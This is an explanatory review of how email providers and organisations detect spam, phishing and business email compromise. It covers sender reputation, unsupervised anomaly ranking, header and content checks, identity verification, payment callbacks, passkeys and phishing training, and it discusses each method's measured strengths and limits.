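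Mueller also saw attackers exploit good reputations by breaking into web servers. A hacked server may already send legitimate mail, or share a block of IP addresses with servers that do. Some spammers spread their mail over many sources and changed it gradually, so no single source attracted attention. Fastmail added domain reputations to deal with this kind of spam. Mueller expected domains to become more important because IPv6, the newer internet addressing system, has so many addresses that losing one hardly matters to a spammer.

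Recent evidence about authenticated attacks is weaker. AegisAI (2026), which sells email security, reports that 72.6% of the successful AI-written attacks in its sample passed authentication. It attributes this to compromised accounts, but attackers can also pass by setting up authentication on a newly registered domain. By comparison, 10.4% of phishing passed DMARC in January 2020. Attackers may well authenticate more of their mail now, but the two samples are too different to show how much more.

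### Honest senders with little history

A sender with few recipients can lose a good reputation because of a single spam report. Google asks all senders to keep their spam-report rate below 0.3%, but one report from a mailing to 300 people is 0.33%. If each recipient has a 0.1% chance of reporting an ordinary newsletter, a mailing of this size has a 26% chance of exceeding the limit. With a million recipients, the same newsletter would draw about 1,000 reports, far below the 3,000 that would reach the limit.

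Operators complained about careless reports long before these rules. Shein (2009), in *Yahoo and their mail filters*, quotes an operator whose customers clicked the spam button more often than "delete", then complained that they had stopped getting his company's mail. Shein suggested ignoring reports until two customers had complained about the same sender within a short time. For the mailing to 300 people, requiring a second report would cut the risk from 26% to about 4%, but it would also give each new spam domain slightly more time before reports counted against it.

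Senders can also inherit a bad reputation from whoever used their address before. The study of phishing networks cites earlier research which found that cloud addresses stayed on blocklists for an average of 20 to 30 days after sending spam. During that time, the cloud provider may assign the address to another customer. Google also enforces its rules faster on new domains than on established ones.

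Engadget's *Gmail verification program lets political campaigns escape its spam filter* describes a programme for US political committees that Google planned to launch on 8 September 2026. Committees that join can bypass the spam filter if they send from a verified domain and users mark less than 0.3% of their messages as spam. A committee that emails a million people could draw almost 3,000 spam reports per mailing and still bypass the filter.

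Reputation systems also favour large providers, because they need evidence from a lot of mail, both good and bad. Taylor hoped that an independent service would offer similar scores to everyone, and Buchheit hoped that Google would publish its own. But Hearn warns that openness would show spammers which features to change. End-to-end encryption would create a further problem, because the provider could no longer read messages to check their links. It would have to trust reports from users' devices, and spammers could fake those reports without sending any mail.

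## Targeted mail: checking identity and relationships, and limiting the damage of a miss

A reputation system needs some of a sender's mail before it can score them, but a fraudster may write only once, to one accountant, from an address with no record. Cidon, Gavish and colleagues (2019), in *High Precision Detection of Business Email Compromise*, explain that most filters look for something known to be harmful, such as malware or a domain with a bad reputation, or for the same content going to hundreds of people. Business email compromise (BEC) often involves neither. In their random sample of 3,000 BEC attacks, about 60% contained no link. Of the full sample, 47% asked for a bank transfer, 40% asked the recipient to click a link, and 12% only tried to start a conversation, which usually led to a request for a transfer.

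Extra checks on mail to the finance department would miss many of these attacks. In a sample from 50 companies, more than half of the recipients were neither executives nor finance or HR staff.

A filter can still identify who the sender claims to be and check whether that person has written from this address before and whether the request fits their relationship with the recipient.

### Why a new address proves little

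*Detecting Credential Spearphishing Attacks in Enterprise Settings* (Ho, Sharma and colleagues, 2017) studied 372.5 million emails sent to and from the Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre, over almost four years. More than 60% of sender names appeared in three emails or fewer. Flagging every new name that never became a regular correspondent would have produced over 1.1 million alerts.

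Familiar senders also changed addresses. Of the names that appeared in at least 100 emails, 52% appeared with more than one address, and about 1.3 million emails came from an address that was new for that name. There were many innocent reasons for this, such as people writing from personal accounts, sharing a name with someone else, or working for organisations with a separate address for each function.

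### Ranking rare events without labels

Ho and colleagues wanted to catch attacks in which an email leads an employee to a fake page that asks for a password. The laboratory's records listed only seven successful attacks of this kind, far too few to train an ordinary classifier. The researchers instead ranked events by how suspicious they were and sent the top of the list to the security team, which could easily handle ten alerts a day.

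Their detector examines an email when somebody clicks a link in it. It measures how often employees had visited the linked site before, and how long before the email's arrival the first visit took place. Two more measurements describe the sender, and they depend on the kind of impersonation:

| Kind of attack | What the detector measures about the sender |
|---|---|
| A trusted person's name with a different address | Days on which this name and address had appeared together; weeks in which the name had sent mail every weekday |
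| An unfamiliar name and address | Days on which the name had sent mail; days on which the address had sent mail |
| A colleague's hijacked account, used from a new IP address | Employees who had logged in from the same city; this colleague's earlier logins from there |

Low values are suspicious, except when measuring how regularly a sender's name appears on mail, where high values are suspicious because a name that appears every weekday is more useful to an impersonator. A click scores one point for each other click that it matches or exceeds in suspicion on every measurement. The example below uses two of the measurements.

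| Click | Earlier visits to the site | Days name and address had appeared together | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 3 | 40 | 1 |
| C | 200 | 0 | 1 |
| D | 500 | 300 | 0 |

Click A is more suspicious than B and D on both measurements, so it scores 2. Click C comes from a completely new sender but leads to a familiar site, so it outranks only D. The method needs no labelled attacks, only a judgement about whether high or low values are suspicious for each measurement.

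Standard methods for finding anomalies also flag unusually harmless values, such as a very high number of previous visits, and events that are odd in only one respect. With ten alerts a day, the best of three standard methods found 4 of the 19 known attack campaigns. The new ranking found 17, including two successful attacks that the laboratory had not previously known about. The best standard method needed 91 alerts a day to match it.

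The false positive rate was about 0.004%, but attacks were so rare that nearly all alerts were false. The detector raised a median of seven alerts a day over 1,232 days, or roughly 500 for each campaign it found. An analyst could check a month's alerts in under 15 minutes, because a glance at the subject, sender and link was usually enough to rule out an attack. The alerts would be a poor basis for blocking mail automatically.

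The 19 campaigns came from the laboratory's records and from alerts raised by other versions of the detector, so the total leaves out any attack that escaped all of them. One of the two missed campaigns used a page hosted on Dropbox, which had a good reputation. The system also could not see visits to encrypted (HTTPS) pages. Most websites now use HTTPS, so an operator would need to record visits on employees' computers instead.

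### A false identity combined with a suspicious request

Cidon and colleagues, who all worked at Barracuda, built a system precise enough to quarantine mail without an analyst. Barracuda sells the system. The first stage examines only the header, checking whether the sender's name matches an employee's, whether that employee has used this address before, and whether replies would go to a different address. It learns each organisation's habits from old mail, and one month's worth is enough. A second stage judges the text or links only if the first finds an apparent impersonation.

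They tested the system on 200 million emails from June 2018, of which they had labelled 4,221 as BEC.

| Stage | Recall | Share of flagged mail that was BEC | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Header check alone | 100% | 11.7% | 1 in 6,300 |
| Header and content | 96.9% | 98.2% | 1 in 5.3 million |

The log-odds formula shows why both stages are necessary. BEC made up about 1 in 47,000 emails, so a message starts with log-odds of about -10.8. A suspicious header adds ln 6,300, or 8.7, which brings the log-odds to about -2, a 12% chance of fraud. Most of the remaining false alarms came from employees who wrote from personal or university addresses. The content has to add another 6 to raise the chance of fraud to 98%.

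The recall figures are less impressive than they look because the researchers found the BEC messages by searching for an employee's name with an unusual sending or reply address, the same pattern the header check detects. They also split the month's mail at random between training and testing, which may have raised recall. The content stage missed one email that asked for gift cards, a request that did not appear in any earlier attack in its training data.

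In five customer organisations that had reported missed attacks, Barracuda's system caught 60 attacks and missed 5 in a month. Two of the missed attacks had unfamiliar content. The other three got through because they impersonated a job title or somebody outside the company, and the system checks only employees' names. It would therefore miss an attacker who posed as a supplier or used an employee's own account. Barracuda has separate detectors for some of these cases.

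### Mail from a colleague's real account

When an attacker hijacks an employee's account, the name and address match, and the message passes authentication. Ho, Cidon and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting and Characterizing Lateral Phishing at Scale*, looked for other evidence in 113 million emails from employees of 92 organisations, all Barracuda customers.

Their detector counts a message's recipients and compares them with the groups employees wrote to in the previous month. It also checks how rare the linked domains are and whether the text contains any of about 150 words and phrases common in phishing. The researchers trained it on mail from April to June 2018 and tested it on mail from July to October, including mail from 40 organisations absent from the training data, which is a stricter test than a random split.

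The detector found 96 of 110 known incidents (87.3%), including 49 that nobody had reported. It raised 316 false alarms in 87.4 million emails, about 1 in 277,000. Three out of four alerts were false, but the average organisation received fewer than one false alarm a month.

The rarity of the linked domain accounted for an estimated 42% of the model's decisions, the number of recipients for 34%, the unusual combination of recipients for 17%, and the suspicious phrases for only 6%. An attacker who rewrites the text with an LLM therefore changes the least important of these features.

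Writing to fewer people would evade the detector better, but it makes the attack less likely to succeed. Attackers in the study took over one more account for every 542 employees they reached, on average. At that rate, a message to 25 people would have about a 5% chance of capturing another account. Only 7% of the attacks used targeted content, so a well-researched message might do much better than this average.

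The known incidents probably underrepresent such careful attacks, because an incident becomes known only if somebody reports it or a detector finds it. The system also covers only messages with links, so it would not detect a hijacked account that asks one colleague to change a bank transfer.

### Checking a claimed identity against known facts

Detectors that rely on past correspondence cannot recognise a fake bank or conference that has never written before. *PiMRef* (Liu, Teoh and colleagues, 2025) checks the sender's claimed identity against a list of 3,650 organisations and the domains they use for email. One model extracts that identity and any request for action from the message. Another matches the identity to the list, even if the attacker has misspelled it. The system raises an alert if the sender's domain does not belong to that organisation and the message requests action.

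If a message claims to come from within the recipient's organisation, PiMRef compares the sender's domain with the recipient's. On one collection of real phishing emails, this check raised recall from 65% to 91%.

PiMRef also caught 86% of 14,672 spear-phishing emails that an LLM had written from researchers' public profiles. SpamAssassin and Rspamd each caught fewer than 1%. An attacker can reword every sentence, but the message still has to claim an identity that the recipient trusts.

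Its false positive rate is too high for automatic blocking. The paper's summary gives 0.81%, but the results list 25 errors in 2,103 legitimate emails, or 1.2%. On a larger set of 90,155, the rate was 0.28%, or about 2,800 false alarms in the earlier example of a million messages. False alarms can arise because many organisations, including the *Wall Street Journal*, send mail through outside companies or a parent company's domain. Exempting the ten senders with the most errors would have removed 86% of them.

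PiMRef's good results still lack independent support. It did hardly better than chance in the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, though that test may not have included the sender addresses PiMRef needs. Its real-world trial had only three volunteers. PiMRef caught all 87 simulated attacks sent to them, and about one alert in ten was false.

Attackers can avoid the check by not claiming a clear identity, though recipients then have less reason to trust them. The check also misses mail from hijacked accounts, because their domains are genuine.

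### Imitating a style and having a history

Attackers can study normal behaviour and copy it. *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells*, an October 2026 article in The Hacker News, reports an argument by Proofpoint, which sells a product that assesses a message's purpose. Proofpoint argues that AI has made behaviour a weaker signal and that filters should assess purpose instead. Its main example is an attacker who wrote to more than 30 estate agents at one company, each from a different account, about a different property and in different words. Every conversation ended with an invitation to a video meeting. The link began at a genuine Google address and redirected to another site.

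The example shows that sender history is little help when a filter has never seen the sender before. Estate agents depend on enquiries from strangers, so they can't treat a first message as suspicious. But these attackers did not imitate an existing relationship, and one campaign can't show how much detection has declined. The article also cites more than 22,000 AI-related complaints to the FBI, but these measure reported crime, not filter performance.

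Independent studies suggest that some of the signals AI can imitate were already weak. In the 2019 study of hijacked accounts, more than 80% of attacks took place during the account owner's normal working hours. Earlier systems that compared messages with a sender's usual writing style and timing had false positive rates of 1% to 10%, which was too high for operators to block mail safely on that evidence, even before LLMs made good imitation easier.

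An attacker can use an LLM to copy a supplier's tone in seconds, but a real history of correspondence is harder to obtain, because the LLM can't put three years of mail from a new address into the customer's mailbox. If the attacker pastes an invented conversation below a message, a filter with access to old mail can check whether the earlier messages exist.

Attackers can build a history with a target by sending harmless mail first. Ho and colleagues noted in 2017 that each such message gives someone another chance to notice the false identity. LLMs reduce the work of keeping the conversation going, so a few weeks of friendly messages should count as only weak evidence that a payment request is genuine.

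Attackers can also gain an email history by taking over an existing account. A filter can then detect them only by changes in the account's behaviour, such as a login from a new city or a request for payment to a new bank account. If the account belongs to a supplier, the customer's filter has no access to the login data. Some of these messages will get through any filter, so an organisation also needs ways to limit the harm they do.

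### Removing mail and checking links after delivery

Barracuda's BEC system works after delivery. The mail provider notifies the system of each new message, and the system moves suspected fraud to a quarantine folder, usually before the user's mail program has downloaded it. After discovering a missed attack, the operator can also search old mail for similar messages. Removing a message doesn't help a recipient who has already paid or entered a password. If the attacker sent only one copy, somebody has to recognise it as fraud before the operator can learn from it.

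A filter that misses a phishing email can still block the attack by checking the link when the recipient clicks it. The check has to follow redirects to the final page, because a link that starts at a trusted site may end elsewhere. In 2017, Ho and colleagues proposed showing a warning page before any link that their detector flagged as suspicious. They calculated that the median employee would have seen two such warnings in nearly four years, few enough that people might still read them.

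Link checks help most when many people receive the same link. *Sunrise to Sunset* (Oest, Zhang and colleagues, 2020), a study of large-scale phishing, found that a small group of campaigns accounted for 89% of victims. Once a provider identifies one of those pages, it can protect everybody who has not yet clicked. But a page made for one person may have no earlier visitors to reveal it. Link checks also cannot catch the 60% of BEC messages that contain no link.

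### Confirming payments by another channel

An organisation can require employees to call a supplier on a number already on file before changing the supplier's bank details. The call checks whether the supplier made the request, so it works equally well against a lookalike domain, a hijacked account and a perfectly written message.

Replying to the email is not a safe substitute. In the 2019 study, some attackers answered recipients who asked whether a message was genuine, then deleted the evidence from the hijacked mailbox. Calling a phone number given in the message is also unsafe, because the attacker may have supplied it.

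In the earlier example, one in 1,000 requests to change bank details was fraudulent. If each fraud would otherwise cause the average reported BEC loss of about $123,000, each confirmation call would save about $123 on average. This is a rough estimate, but most calls take only a few minutes.

The rule protects only the transactions it covers, so it does not stop an employee from sending tax records, buying gift cards or entering a password on a fake page. It can also fail if an attacker has already changed the phone number on file, or if employees skip the call because a manager seems to be in a hurry.

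### Sign-in keys bound to the genuine site

Anyone who knows a password can use it. If someone types a one-time code into a fake page, the attacker can also use it immediately on the real one. Security keys and passkeys avoid this by tying the sign-in to the site's domain.

When a user registers with a site, the device creates a pair of keys for that site's domain. It keeps the private key and gives the site the public one. At each sign-in, the site sends a random number and the browser adds the domain the user is visiting. The device signs both with the private key, and the site checks the signature. On a lookalike domain, the device finds no matching key, so even a user who was fooled by the email can't give the attacker a valid signature.

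This would protect against much of the phishing in the 2019 study, where the recent links that researchers opened led to fake Office 365 login pages. It would also leave attackers with fewer hijacked accounts to use for more convincing fraud.

Sign-in keys don't prevent an employee from approving a false invoice. An attacker can also bypass them if malware steals the record that keeps a user signed in, if the user grants a malicious app access to the mailbox, or if the service still accepts a password as a fallback.

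### What training adds

Training is meant to help recipients recognise phishing that the filter missed. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment in which more than 19,500 employees of a large US healthcare organisation received ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months. Employees who had recently completed the annual security course were not significantly less likely to fall for the simulated emails. Training shown to people after they failed a simulation lowered later failure rates by only about 1.7 percentage points on average.

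A reduction of that size hardly matters when an attacker needs only one victim. Suppose 10% of untrained employees and 8.3% of trained ones would enter their password on a fake page. If 50 people receive the message, the chance that at least one enters a password is 99.5% without training and 98.7% with it. With sign-in keys, the attacker could not use the fake page to sign in to any of their accounts.

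Employees' reports are still valuable. Users reported 1,694 of the 1,902 phishing emails from hijacked accounts in the 2019 study, and each report can help an operator find and remove other copies. One recipient noticing the fraud may be enough for this, while preventing every click requires all of them to notice.

Specific information about a suspicious message may help more than a general training course. Liu and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to judge ten emails. Those who saw PiMRef's explanation of the claimed identity and the requested action were significantly more accurate, and about 13.5 seconds faster per email. But the volunteers knew they were looking for phishing, while busy employees usually aren't looking for it.
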